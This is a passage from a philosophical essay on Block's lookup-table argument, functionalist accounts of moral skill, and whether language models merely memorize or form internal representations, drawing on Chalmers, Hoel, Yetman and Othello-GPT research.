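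Shieber then worked out how many entries there could be. He allowed one bit for each of the smallest volumes that could store one under current physics, and rounded the capacity of the universe up to 10²⁰⁰ bits. Written English carries about one bit of information per character, because most letters are easy to predict from those before them. In effect, the number of things a person might plausibly say doubles with each character. That number exceeds 10²⁰⁰ after about 670 characters, or 140 words, which take less than a minute to say. Even if the universe could hold 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as much as Shieber assumed, a conversation of about 800 words would be enough to exceed its capacity.

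Block had suggested that the table might fit inside a human head if matter were infinitely divisible. Shieber replies that dividing matter more finely would not help. According to the holographic principle in modern physics, the surface area of a region limits how much information it can hold, whatever the matter inside is like. This limits the universe's capacity to about 10¹²⁰ bits. Even a judge who chose from only 1,000 remarks at each of 50 turns could have 10¹⁵⁰ different conversations, which is too many to store.

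Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, also accounted for signal travel time. Even if the store filled the universe, the machine could use only entries close enough for a signal to arrive during the test. He calculated that this cuts the longest test a memorizing machine could pass from about 37 seconds to about 27, and that the limit based on surface area cuts it to about 18. A machine with a radius of one mile that stored a trillion bits in each cubic centimeter would last less than six seconds. In a 2015 blog post, *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence*, he wrote that a test this short is "no Turing Test at all".

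These figures weaken one side of Block's dilemma, because a pure table in our universe could not postpone the combinatorial explosion long enough for a serious test. They also give good reason to doubt that a real machine is secretly a complete lookup table. Shieber (2014) concludes that the objection from memorizing machines is invalid, but this is true only if the Turing test is treated as a source of evidence. Block's example still refutes a definition of intelligence as the capacity to pass the test.

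The calculation also doesn't rule out other unintelligent methods, and Shieber said in 2007 that he had answered only Block's argument and had not shown that the test is sufficient for intelligence. The calculation also works only if the questions come from the whole range of things people could ask. A letter to an advice columnist is often longer than 140 words, so no machine could store a reply to every possible letter. But many real letters are about the same few troubles, and a machine with several thousand stock replies might satisfy most writers. Its failures would appear only when someone's circumstances were unusual.

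### What would a compact program need?

McDermott gives another reason to think the table might be intelligent. A computer running for an hour can pass through only finitely many states. If it never returns to the same state, its possible histories form a branching tree like Block's. An intelligent program would have such a tree too, so the tree alone doesn't show that a machine is unintelligent.

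McDermott is right about the tree, but a diagram of everything a program might do is different from a store that the program searches. An ordinary program uses the same small set of instructions throughout the conversation to move from one state to the next, while the table has a separate entry for each step.

McDermott also discusses Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot's suggestion that the table would matter only if Turing had been defining thought. On their reading, Turing claimed only that, in the actual world, any machine that does well in his test thinks. McDermott says he can't see what difference other possible worlds make. They do make a difference, because Turing's claim, read this way, could be true even if a table in some other world passed the test without thinking. So the fact that the table can't be built helps Turing, but not Block's behaviorist.

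In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2011) pointed out that the table, however large, is finite. He assumed that two people would never need to exchange more than 10²⁰ bits before one decided that the other was conscious. Some program could therefore give every reply a person would give, so no theorem about what computers can compute in principle could show that they will never pass the Turing test. The important question is how quickly the resources a program needs grow with the length of the conversation. Doubling the length roughly squares the size of a lookup table, while a program whose needs grow with the square of the length, a kind of polynomial growth, would need only four times the resources.

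Aaronson considered the possibility that nothing much smaller than the table could pass the test, and found no compelling evidence for it. John Searle argued that a program could pass without understanding anything. Many people have replied that he makes his program seem mindless by encouraging readers to picture something like a giant table. They say that if a compact program passed, the best explanation of its success would include representations of abstract concepts and abilities to learn and reason. Aaronson finds this reply very interesting, but is reluctant to conclude that a machine has a mind *because* the resources it needs grow polynomially.

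His caution is sensible, because small size is not itself a skill. Compressing a file of a counsellor's letters to half its length doesn't make it judge any better. But compactness does show that a machine can't have a separate entry for every case. If a trillion-parameter model gave the right verdict for every combination of 60 features, each bit it stored would have to serve about 320,000 combinations on average. The hotel robot seemed to lack judgment because each of its right responses came from a separate entry. That can't be true of the model, because something inside it must do the same job on many different evenings.

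In a universe like ours, good performance over a large enough range of cases is evidence of compact processing, but that is not yet evidence of moral skill. The part of the model that it uses across these cases might respond to danger, or to something that usually accompanies danger, such as slurred speech. We could test which by giving the model a case where a guest slurs his words because of an old injury. The wider the range of cases a compact system gets right, the harder it is to explain its success by a substitute like slurred speech.

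### Language models, lookup tables and consciousness

The dispute about impossible tables has recently resurfaced in an argument about consciousness. In *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel (2025) argues that language models aren't conscious because a lookup table could match their outputs. He compares what a theory of consciousness predicts from a system's workings with what observers infer from its behavior.

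1. A scientific theory of consciousness must be open to refutation, so its predictions must be able to differ from what observers infer from behavior.
2. A language model, a simpler neural network with one hidden layer, and a lookup table can all have the same outputs.
3. Suppose a theory says that the model is conscious and the table isn't. Replacing one with the other changes the prediction but not the behavior, and Hoel holds that such a mismatch refutes the theory.
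4. Suppose instead that the theory says they are all conscious. It then depends only on outputs, so no observation of behavior could refute it, and Hoel calls it trivial.
5. Therefore, no acceptable theory says that the language model is conscious.

Hoel includes the simpler network to bring the model closer to the table. A network with one internal unit for every possible input amounts to a table. A narrower network can give the same outputs with fewer units, so Hoel says the two differ only in how far they compress the same information. He thinks the argument may not apply to humans because they keep learning, whereas a language model's parameters stay fixed after release. He adds that substitutes for a human brain may be impossible even to define, while the chain from language model to table is "literally constructible via known methods".

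In *Any Realizable Implementation of a Sufficiently Large Lookup Table Must Be Conscious*, Julian D'Costa (2026) objects to that last claim. He calculated the size of a table for Pythia-12B, a fairly small language model that takes up about 40 gigabytes and reads at most 2,048 word fragments at a time. The table would need about 1.8 × 10⁹⁶⁴¹ bytes. Data centers covering every planet in the galaxy would be too small by a factor of about 10⁹⁵⁹⁹. D'Costa argues that observers can't infer anything from the behavior of a table that could never exist, so Hoel has nothing to compare with the language model.

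Hoel replied beneath D'Costa's post that a substitute doesn't have to be buildable. He argued that if physicists could define a machine that would refute general relativity, they would be wrong to ignore it just because it was too big to build. He also pointed out that the table is only one end of his chain, and that the simpler networks raise the same problem. Hoel is right that an imaginary case can test a theory, for the same reason that Block was. But he had also argued that his argument applies more strongly to language models than to people because the chain can be built, and D'Costa's figures weaken that contrast.

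D'Costa also claims, more modestly, that anyone who sees a machine behave like a modern language model can infer that it has some nontrivial internal structure. Hoel's reply does not refute this claim, because the claim concerns machines that people actually meet. It applies to moral skill as well as to consciousness, since it counts against the suspicion that a versatile adviser merely looks up its answers. The claim in D'Costa's title is much stronger, since a machine can have a complicated structure without being conscious.

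Hoel's second step also applies to skill, because it repeats Block's point that different processes can produce the same outputs. His third step, which uses outward behavior to test a theory, doesn't apply to skill, because people can discover how a performer works and revise their view of its skill. That test is more tempting for consciousness, since nobody can observe another being's experience directly. When people learned that Jones was copying his moves from two grandmasters, they had evidence that he lacked skill at chess, and they could still hold that skill depends on how a player chooses moves. If Hoel's third step applied to skill, it would refute every theory that credits a hotel clerk with judgment but not a table that behaves just as she does.

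Compression and continual learning may also matter differently to consciousness and to skill. Hoel may be right that compression makes no difference to consciousness, but it matters to skill because it is a sign that one part of a system guides many verdicts. Continual learning may matter to consciousness, and some philosophers also think a skilled agent must be able to learn. But if an illness left the clerk unable to form lasting memories, she could still see that Leonard was too drunk to drive.

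## Can functionalists deny skill to the table and grant it to a machine?

When a hotel clerk refuses car keys to one guest who has drunk whisky and another who has drunk gin, the same concern for safety guides both decisions. The lookup table has a separate entry for each. The clerk and the table therefore differ in internal organization, and functionalists define mental states by their place in such an organization. Functionalists can deny that the table has moral skill and still credit a machine with it, provided the machine's parts affect one another in the right way, though it is much harder to say what the right way is.

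Block's *Troubles with Functionalism* illustrates this kind of organization with a machine that sells Coke for ten cents.

| Coin | If the machine is waiting for ten cents | If it is waiting for five more cents |
|---|---|---|
| Nickel | Gives nothing, then waits for five more cents | Gives a Coke, then waits for ten cents |
| Dime | Gives a Coke, then waits for ten cents | Gives a Coke and a nickel, then waits for ten cents |

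The two waiting states could be positions of a lever or charges in a chip. One of them counts as waiting for five more cents because a nickel puts the machine into it, and another nickel then makes the machine release a Coke and return to the other state. Functionalists think that wants and beliefs are states of this general kind in a vastly more complicated system, though none of them thinks that this machine wants a nickel.

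Block (2007) points out in *What Is Functionalism?* that functionalists think of mental states as causes of behavior, whereas behaviorists such as Ryle did not. Most functionalists never claimed that the right outputs are enough for having a mind, so Block's table doesn't refute them.

Block expected his machine to cause functionalists some trouble. He had already argued against them by imagining robots controlled by people inside their heads, and some functionalists had replied that hidden differences could not matter to intelligence if they never affected behavior. Anyone who agrees that the table is unintelligent has to give up that reply, but functionalism has other defenses.

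In *Four Challenges to Functionalism*, Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson (2007) argue that the table refutes one kind of functionalism, called input-output functionalism. On this view, a mind needs internal states, but only their overall effect on outputs matters. A mind is then like an amplifier, since anything that makes a signal stronger is an amplifier, however it works.

### The table has internal states too

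A functionalist can't simply say that nothing goes on inside the table, because the hotel robot has to keep its place in the tree of possible evenings. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson call that place the active node, meaning the set of entries that the robot will search next. When Leonard orders a whisky, the robot moves to a new node. That node affects what the robot does next and, together with the next input, which node follows, so it has the sort of causes and effects that functionalists ask for.

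Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson answer that the past determines only which node is active, not what the node contains. They compare the table to a recipe for roast duck that ends by sending the cook to another recipe for the sauce. The duck recipe has no influence on the ingredients listed in the sauce recipe. In thinking, by contrast, the content of a later thought usually depends on the content of earlier ones. The clerk hears about the six whiskies at eight o'clock and concludes that Leonard is drunk. At nine, that belief combines with what she knows about driving. If a brain scientist used a probe to put the proof of a famous theorem into someone's head, that person's announcing it would be no sign of intelligence, because the proof didn't grow out of anything the person had thought before.

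Pelczar rejects this answer in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*. He is an input-output functionalist who accepts that Block's machine has beliefs and intelligence. In his version, an Excel workbook controls a human body. Each sheet pairs every possible input with an output and the number of the next sheet to open. Pelczar points out that which sheet is open depends on everything that has happened so far, so the body's tendencies do change with experience.

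Pelczar also doubts that it matters whether someone wrote the sheets in advance. Suppose that before a man's birth, a demon wrote down in a notebook every way his brain could ever respond. The notebook would not stop him from thinking. Now suppose that his brain states could not cause later ones, and that the demon moved his brain from each state to the next by consulting the notebook. Pelczar thinks the man would still have all his beliefs. Many early modern philosophers thought that God brought about every change in the world in roughly this way, and they were not contradicting themselves when they said they believed it.

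Pelczar is right that writing something down in advance is harmless in itself. But his second case depends on how the demon chooses the next state. If he applies the same general laws to each part of the brain, the parts still depend on one another in the usual ways, through the demon. If he turns to a separate page for each complete history, the brain only displays what a lookup table dictates, and it is no longer obvious that the man is thinking. So Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson would do better to base their case on the lack of general connections between the entries than on when someone wrote them.

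Pelczar also gives a positive argument that beliefs and desires are whatever is most directly responsible for the behavior we take as a sign of them, and that in the brain this is the way its outputs depend on its inputs. Most functionalists would dispute the first step. People explain the clerk's readiness to refuse drunk drivers by her good judgment, which would not be much of an explanation if her judgment were nothing more than that readiness.

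### Parts that vary separately

David Chalmers has given a more exact account of what the table lacks. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996), he argues that a physical system carries out a given computation when, roughly, its states cause one another in the pattern the computation specifies, and would still do so in circumstances that never arise. The simplest kind of specification, a finite-state automaton like the description of the Coke machine, lists a system's overall states without dividing them into parts.

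A lookup table can satisfy such a description. A vending machine could have a separate entry for every sequence of up to twenty nickels and dimes, about two million entries. We can group all the nodes that the machine reaches after sequences that leave the customer owing five cents, and call the group "waiting for five more cents". Whenever the machine is in that group, a nickel produces a Coke and moves the machine to a node outside the group, as the description requires. Someone defending the hotel robot could likewise group all the nodes that follow heavy drinking and call the group "registering danger".

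Chalmers gives a stranger example of the same problem. One machine prints 0 whatever number it receives, while another works out whether the number is prime and prints 0 either way. If an engineer adds a dial and a record of past inputs to the first machine, a clever enough grouping of its states makes it count as testing for primes.

His solution is to require states with parts. In what he calls a combinatorial-state automaton, the overall state is a list of values [S¹, S², …, Sⁿ], and a rule for each part gives its next value from the present values and the input. A physical system carries out the computation only if a distinct region of it corresponds to each part, and the parts affect one another as the rules require for every combination of values. In a very simplified clerk, one part might register danger and another the promise. Either could change without the other, and together they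 would determine what she does. The hotel robot can't be divided in this way, because only its place in the tree changes, and "danger" and "promise" are just two ways of sorting the same places.

Chalmers found that some systems still qualify when they should not. Suppose a system has three parts, and at every step each part becomes a complete record of all three parts and the latest input. Each part then holds so much information that someone could again group the states to fit almost any specification. But the records triple in length at each step, so after 100 steps they are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as long, and no such machine could exist for more than a moment. Chalmers still thinks it should not count, and suggests also requiring that a uniform mechanism underlie each transition, though he left it to others to define "uniform" exactly.

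Brown (2012), in *Combinatorial-state automata and models of computation*, objects that these automata are too powerful, since they can perform any computation in a single step. The rule for that step could itself be a lookup table, a gigantic list of cases, so the missing requirement of uniformity would have to exclude such rules. Functionalists can already exclude any lookup table that somebody might build, but Block's argument concerned merely possible machines, and no finished definition covers those yet.

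### How detailed should the description be?

Even with structured states, functionalists have to decide how much detail to include. Block uses a deliberately silly theory of pain to show the danger of including too little. In this theory, skin damage causes pain, pain causes worry and a cry of "ouch", and worry wrinkles the brow. An engineer could easily build a machine with artificial skin, a movable brow, a recorded "ouch" and two internal states connected in this way, but it would not be in pain. Similarly, a functionalist might define concern for safety as whatever state is caused by someone's drinking and leads to withholding their car keys, but a key cabinet with a breathalyzer would meet that definition.

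Block calls this fault liberalism, and the opposite fault chauvinism. A theorist could exclude the cabinet by adding facts about human psychology, such as how many things people can keep in mind at once. But this would also exclude Block's Martians and any machine that judged well by other means. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson note that a being could then fail to qualify because its internal processors were better than ours.

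Functionalists disagree about where the description should come from. David Lewis and David Armstrong based theirs on common sense, or what everybody knows about how beliefs, desires and feelings work. Jerry Fodor and Hilary Putnam left it to scientific psychology to discover the relevant states. Block calls this second approach psychofunctionalism and argues that no version of functionalism avoids both faults.

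Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson think that common sense is enough to exclude the table, because everyone knows that people's beliefs develop out of their earlier beliefs and experiences. They add that we judge by intuition that the table has no thoughts, and that common-sense functionalists try to respect clear intuitions. This explains why their theory fits the usual verdict, but it gives someone who doesn't share the intuition little reason to accept that verdict.

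According to *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (Chalmers, 2012), a system should be described in enough detail to capture how its behavior comes about. For a brain, that probably means the level of neurons or something coarser. Chalmers argues that any system with the same organization at that level would share the brain's mental properties, apart from those that depend on its surroundings. This view is not chauvinist, because it leaves open that systems organized differently have minds too. For the same reason, it doesn't settle whether a machine that was never modeled on a brain has any skill.

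Common sense may be a better guide to moral skill than to pain. People have to choose advisers, bring up children and argue about hard cases, so they know a good deal about what judging well involves. A good judge notices what matters, gives it the right weight and reconsiders when the facts turn out to be different. This description is far less detailed than a map of neurons and far more detailed than a list of inputs and outputs. It excludes the key cabinet, which has nothing to weigh against drunkenness, without excluding a Martian. The boundary is vague, since a cabinet that also allowed for medical emergencies would come slightly closer to qualifying. Vagueness is less of a problem for skill, which comes in degrees, than for an all-or-nothing property.

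### Robots that calculate what a person would do

Some of Block's other machines are harder for functionalists to classify, because they work out their responses instead of looking them up. One is the computer that tracks every particle in a person's body. Another contains a theory of the brain and the current state of each of the person's neurons. A third contains a psychological theory and a description of her current state of mind. Each computer calculates what she would do, and a robot does it.

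Suppose the hotel installs a robot of the psychological kind, modeled on its best clerk. When Leonard asks for his keys, the robot's computer calculates that the clerk would notice he was drunk, worry more about the danger than about the broken promise, and keep the keys, so the robot keeps them. Nobody has written a table entry for that evening. The computer uses the same description of the clerk's worry whether a guest has drunk gin or has not slept for two days.

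Block doubted that such a robot thinks. He imagined replacing the computer with a tiny man who reads only Chinese and has a Chinese manual about the person's psychology. Someone asks the robot in English who its favorite philosopher is. The man works out from the manual that the person would make the sound "Heraclitus", and makes the robot produce it. He understands neither the question nor the answer. Block concluded that the robot simulates the person's thoughts without thinking them, and saw no reason why putting a computer in the man's place would change that. But he admitted that a serious argument would need much more than this.

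Functionalists can agree that the man understands nothing, because they are interested in the whole system. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson discuss a man in Dallas called Tex, who controls a robot in Kowloon by following a rule book. The robot lives as a Cantonese-speaking woman. They say Tex knows no Chinese but the woman does, and that she consists of the book, the robot, the radio link and parts of Tex's brain. They compare this to a Macintosh that runs Windows by imitating another computer's chip. The Macintosh system has no information about the menus in the Windows programs, although its activity produces them.

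William Lycan gave a reply of this sort to one of Block's earlier robots, which had a crowd of little men in its head. He asked readers to imagine shrinking to the size of a molecule and standing inside a person's sensory cortex. They would see molecules bouncing about, and it might seem absurd that this had anything to do with an experience. Lycan thought that people deny the robot a mind for the same reason, because they are looking at the little men and not at the whole. Block admitted that this changes people's intuitions. He answered with a robot in which one man does all the work, leaving no crowd to distract anyone. He also warned against relying on intuitions without asking where they come from. He thought intuitions about the table come from its extremely simple processing. This is a reason to trust them more than intuitions about the robots, whose processing is complex.

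Block's robot is open to much the same objection as the table, because its states of mind have no parts. A card on the wall of its head shows a letter that stands for the robot's entire state of mind. When the card shows G and light 17 comes on, one man in the crowd inside presses button 191 and changes the card to M. That is his only task, and other men handle other combinations. A functionalist who requires structured states can deny that this robot has a mind and still accept that a robot has one if its crowd has a person for each neuron.

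Block himself allowed that some robots run by symbol-manipulating homunculi are intelligent. He thought that others lack intelligence because the causal relations among their states don't mirror those among ours. This test suits functionalists well, and the hotel's new robot might pass it. If the computer has a separate item for each of the clerk's mental states and updates them step by step, the item for her worry will affect the item for her decision the way her worry affects her decision. Chalmers argues that a simulated hurricane is not a hurricane because a hurricane needs real wind, but that a property consisting in a pattern of causes is present wherever the pattern is. If he is right, the robot has the clerk's skill in an odd form. A computer that skipped the steps between the question and the final movement by using a mathematical shortcut might not have it.

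There seems to be good judgment somewhere in this system, even though the robot may seem only to predict what the clerk would do and never to judge what to do. The robot would certainly repeat the clerk's mistakes, but if Leonard's wife pointed one out, the computer would calculate how the clerk would reconsider, and the robot would change course accordingly. It is less clear whether to credit the robot or the simulated clerk inside it.

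The particle-tracking computer has no separate item for worry, only a pattern among a huge number of positions and speeds. Block thought such a machine would just be calculating trajectories, but one could equally say that a brain is just moving ions. If the pattern of causes is what matters, the particle-tracking robot has the same claim to skill as the others.

### A functional specification of moral skill

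A functionalist who wants to credit some machines with moral skill, but not the table, could require internal states that meet the following conditions. None of the philosophers above has endorsed this proposal.

1. They register morally relevant features of a situation, such as danger, a promise or someone's distress.
2. They are shared across cases, so that the same state registers the danger from a guest who has drunk gin and from one who has not slept.
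3. They trade off against one another, so that a strong reason can outweigh a weak one.
4. New information can defeat them. If the six whiskies turn out to have been ginger ale, the worry about Leonard disappears, and so does whatever depended on it.
5. They guide what the system does, and don't merely accompany it.
6. The system can correct them, and a correction carries over to other judgments that rely on the same state. It need not remember the correction forever, so an amnesiac clerk can still qualify.

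The moral lookup table fails nearly all of these. Its active node carries information about Leonard's drinking, but only as part of a record of everything that has happened. The table has no separate state for danger that could recur on another evening, outweigh a promise or be corrected. When the robot learns about the ginger ale, it moves to a row where someone has already allowed for that fact.

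A small rule-following program does better than the table. Suppose it assigns two danger points for each drink and eight for two nights without sleep. On the other side, it assigns three points for a promise and five for an urgent need for the car. It keeps the keys only when the danger points exceed the others combined.

| Situation | Danger | Promise | Need | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary evening | 0 | 3 | 0 | Hand over the keys |
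| Six whiskies | 12 | 3 | 0 | Keep them |
| Six glasses of ginger ale | 0 | 3 | 0 | Hand them over |
| Two whiskies, and a sick child whom nobody else can drive to the hospital | 4 | 3 | 5 | Hand them over |
| Six whiskies and the same child | 12 | 3 | 5 | Keep them |

People may disagree with the point values, but the program has a state for danger that it uses in every case and weighs against other things. The child's need outweighs two whiskies but not six, although nobody wrote a rule for either combination. If an engineer learns that missing sleep is worse than she thought, she can correct the program's verdict on every sleepless guest by changing one number, whereas in the table she would have to change each row for such a guest.

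However, the program registers only what is on its list, so it won't detect that Leonard is frightened of someone waiting outside. It also can't revise its own points. The people who chose the features and set the numbers supplied much of the judgment, so the program has at most a thin and narrow skill.

A trained neural network could meet more of the conditions, because nobody has to list the features in advance. Training might give it a state that registers fear as well as drunkenness, and new information in a conversation might change that state and everything that depends on it. But training might instead leave it with a state that responds to the word "whisky", or with many unconnected habits. Its general design doesn't show which of these happened, so researchers have to test its behavior and examine its internals.

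Networks also raise a problem for the requirement that excluded the table. Their states are often patterns of activity spread over many units, and the patterns for danger and for a promise may overlap. If each state needed its own region, as in Chalmers's definition, such a network would fail too. Chalmers suspected that this requirement was too strict, since ordinary computers also move data around their memory, and thought that a weaker form of independence might be enough. One possible test is whether the same internal change has the same kind of effect in many situations. Adding the pattern for danger to a network might make it more cautious with any guest on any evening, whereas making the table more cautious would require finding a different row to jump to each time.

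### Feeling, consciousness and biology

Some critics will say that a system could meet all six conditions and detect what matters without caring about it. Véliz would say this of any machine that does not feel, because she holds that beings without feelings cannot value anything. The specification doesn't answer her objection, because it describes what moral judgment does and not what it feels like. Chalmers similarly distinguishes psychological properties, such as learning and belief, from phenomenal ones, such as the way pain feels. A functional description can capture moral skill if that skill is a psychological property like learning, but it leaves out part of the skill if nobody can understand distress without having felt something like it.

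Chalmers argues that the right organization also brings consciousness. Suppose a brain and a silicon copy of it had the same organization but different experiences. Engineers could turn one into the other by replacing a small part at a time, and at some stage a small replacement would change the experience, say from red to blue. If they installed both versions of that part with a switch between them, they could flip the person's experience back and forth without her noticing, because nothing in the organization of her thoughts would change. Chalmers finds this absurd. Even if he is right, his argument covers only machines that copy a brain's organization in fine detail, which the hotel's small program and today's networks don't do.

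Other critics think that biology matters. In 2022, after a Google engineer said that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient, Block pointed out on Twitter that the only systems we know to be sentient process information by turning electrical signals into chemical ones and back. "We would be foolish to suppose that fact is unimportant," he wrote, as Pelczar reports. Pelczar takes Block to be making biology a condition for having a mind at all, but the remark is about sentience. It is harder to see why skill should depend on chemistry. If surgeons replaced the clerk's neurons one by one with chips that did the same work, she would go on noticing drunk guests, weighing her promises and admitting her mistakes. A critic who thinks she would lose her skill has to say what she could no longer do or, if she could still do everything she did before, why she would count as less skilled.

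## Are today's language models lookup tables?

No language model can be the complete table that Block imagined, because such a table would not fit in the universe. But a model could still be a partial table that stores many passages of human writing, retrieves whichever best matches a user's question, and fails when nothing matches. If so, its good moral advice would deserve no more credit than the reply in the counsellor's file.

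### From a prompt to the next word

A language model first splits the user's text, called the prompt, into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In Millière and Buckner's example, GPT-4 splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics". The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and revises these lists in a series of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets the numbers for one token draw on those for earlier tokens, so the numbers for "it" can depend on those for the word "it" refers to. After the last layer, the model scores every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. After "Leonard has drunk six whiskies, so he shouldn't", it might give "drive" a probability of 0.8 and "sing" a probability of 0.01. A program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again for the next one.

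The model's parameters start out random, so its first predictions are no better than chance. Training compares each prediction with the token that actually comes next in some human text, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Over billions of steps, this favors anything that improves prediction. Storing the text would help, but so would learning a general method such as addition, which would make the model better at predicting what follows "36 + 59 =" wherever it appeared.

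Knowing that a model learned from text isn't enough to determine which method it learned. *Against LLM Reductionism* (Grunewald 2023) compares training to evolution. Evolution selected people for reproducing but gave them desires for sex and prestige that are not about reproduction, as the use of contraception shows. Millière and Buckner use the name "Redescription Fallacy" for the argument that a model can't have some ability because its operations are only next-token predictions or linear algebra. By the same reasoning, a piano couldn't produce harmony because it is only hammers striking strings. Exposing the fallacy doesn't show that a model has the ability, however.

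### Yetman's conditions for representation

In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) asks whether these models work partly by processing representations, as human and animal minds seem to, or entirely by memorization and random draws from a table. Some critics appear to hold the second view. In 2021, Emily Bender and colleagues described a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data. Yetman, who holds the first view, points out that this could describe the model's task, which is to combine words according to how they occur together in texts. The description conflicts with Yetman's view only if it means that the model performs this task by drawing on a stored list.

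Machine learning researchers use "representation" for almost anything between a network's input and its output, and in that sense models trivially have representations. Yetman sets a higher standard, by which an internal state R of a system represents a feature z if R meets four conditions.

1. R carries information about z.
2. The system can exploit that information.
3. Exploiting it enables robust behavior related to z, meaning behavior that small changes in circumstances don't upset.
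4. R plays a causal role in the mechanism that produces this behavior.

The first condition uses a standard measure called mutual information, I(R, z) = H(z) − H(z | R). H(z) is the uncertainty about z, and H(z | R) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows R. Suppose a hotel guest is drunk on half of all evenings, which makes the uncertainty one bit. If a machine has a state that is on exactly when the guest is drunk, knowing the state removes all the uncertainty, so the state carries one bit of information. A state that goes on and off at random carries no information about whether the guest is drunk.

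Carrying information about something isn't enough to represent it, because almost everything carries information about something else. A map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets and about the ink at the factory that printed it. Its owner uses it to find her way, so for her it represents the streets and not the ink. If she could use it only to soak up spilled milk, it would not represent the streets for her either.

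Yetman's four conditions may be too weak to exclude Block's machine, since the hotel robot's place in its tree of possible evenings arguably meets them all. Yetman could reply that a representation should explain behavior in many circumstances at once, but none of the conditions requires this. A state could therefore meet all four without amounting to much skill.

This doesn't affect Yetman's argument about real models, because any table they contain must be incomplete. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 can't give the answer to 13 × 12, but someone who knows how to multiply can work it out. Yetman calls tables "unproductive" for this reason. If a model does well on inputs unlike anything in its training data, it is probably doing more than looking up answers.

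### Othello and colors

Yetman's main example is Othello-GPT, a small model described in *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022). In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change color. Li's group trained the model only to predict a legal next move, using 20 million random legal games written as lists of moves such as "D6". They didn't tell it the rules or show it a board. On new games, its first choice was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training.

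To check whether the model had memorized games, the researchers trained it on a different 20 million games, none of which began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. This withheld a quarter of the game tree, for which a list of memorized games would have had no entries. The model still chose legal moves 99.98% of the time. Li's group acknowledged that different orders of moves can lead to the same position, so the model may have met some of the test positions in training. But the model was given only moves, not boards. To use a familiar position, it would first have had to work out that position from an unfamiliar list of moves, which a table of games can't do.

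The researchers also trained small classifiers, called probes, to tell from the model's internal activity whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probe was wrong about 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. They then altered the activity so that the probe's output showed a different disc on one square, and the model's predictions changed to match the altered board. Yetman concludes from this and later work that Othello-GPT has states that meet all four conditions. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models on the game and found that all of them learned the layout of the board.

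Yetman's second example is a test by Patel and Pavlick of a GPT model trained on ordinary text. They gave it 60 examples of color names paired with codes for amounts of red, green and blue, such as [255, 165, 0] for orange, then asked it to name colors from a different part of the spectrum. The right name was among the model's three most probable answers 34% of the time. Since the model might have remembered the codes from its training, they also rotated the whole color space. This gave every color a new code but kept the distances and directions between colors, much as turning a map keeps the towns in the same arrangement. The model scored 36% with the rotated codes and about 13% with randomly scrambled ones, which Yetman treats as chance.

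Memorized color codes can't explain the rotated result, because the rotation made those codes wrong. But even with three guesses, the model failed almost two-thirds of the time, though some failures were near misses, such as "wine" for "dark red". It had evidently learned something about how colors are related, but not enough to name them reliably. Othello-GPT is better evidence against the table view, because it was almost always right and changing its internal states changed its moves. However, it is a tiny model that learned only one game.

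### Fuzzy tables and compressed text

Someone who thinks models are lookup tables can reply that a table needn't require an exact match. A "fuzzy hash table" groups similar inputs and gives them similar outputs. Yetman imagines an English–French translator that stores *chat* for "cat" and *chaton* for "kitten", and groups words by their pairs of neighboring letters. "Kitty" isn't in the table, but it shares "ki", "it" and "tt" with "kitten", so the translator correctly returns *chaton*.

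Yetman answers that this is itself a way of using representations, because the translator compares each new word with stored features. That seems right, but those features concern only spelling. The translator would turn "kite" into *chaton*, because all three letter pairs in "kite" also occur in "kitten". A model that sorted moral questions by their wording might likewise advise withholding car keys from a guest who had eaten one whisky truffle, because the question mentions whisky.

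The writer Ted Chiang raised a related objection when he compared ChatGPT to a "blurry JPEG" of the text on the web. A JPEG file saves space by discarding some of a picture's detail. According to Chiang, a model's answers look original because it has lost the exact wording of its sources, not because it can reason. Yetman replies that the better a system predicts a text, the less of it the system has to store, so a model that compresses well must have found regularities in the text. Compression may therefore be how a model forms representations. This answers the claim that models have no representations, but the regularities that save the most space might concern an advice columnist's style more than the problems people write in about.

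### How much do models memorize?

Yetman accepts that models sometimes rely on stored text. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) reports how readily various models continue passages from books word for word. Most models had memorized little of some books, but the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and 3.1 appear to have memorized most of several books and all of a few.

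Recall can also be harder to spot. According to the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), models can combine several similar passages into one memory, so an answer may be largely recalled even if it matches no single source. The survey also reports evidence that larger models are likely to memorize more unless developers take steps to prevent it.

Memorization can make test scores misleading. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, describe evidence that GPT-4 did much worse than reported on programming contest problems that were missing from its training data. They also discuss GPT-3, which did about as well as nine-year-old children on standard stories that test whether someone understands that other people can have false beliefs, but much worse when the stories were changed slightly. Both models are old, and newer ones may do better on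 these tests, but new tests can also leak into training data.

Tang (2026) raises a similar doubt about chess in *Generalization or Memorization?*. Tang trained a model with only 25 million parameters on pairs of positions and best moves. On 600 checkmate puzzles, it beat a 3-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained on chess. Tang argues that pattern-matching largely explains the high scores of chess-trained language models. If so, the scores are poor evidence that these models understand the game. But pattern-matching differs from looking up positions, because one pattern can fit many positions the model has never seen.

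### Collections of narrow rules

A model could also rely on rules that are more general than table entries but less general than the right method. Yetman imagines a driver called Maha, whose partner asks her to pick up their children from school on her way home. She has never driven to the school from where she is. If she comes home with the children, she may have used a map, tried every road, or followed a habit of turning right when lost, which happens to work in this town. Her success alone doesn't show which she did, but roadworks on one of the right turns might.

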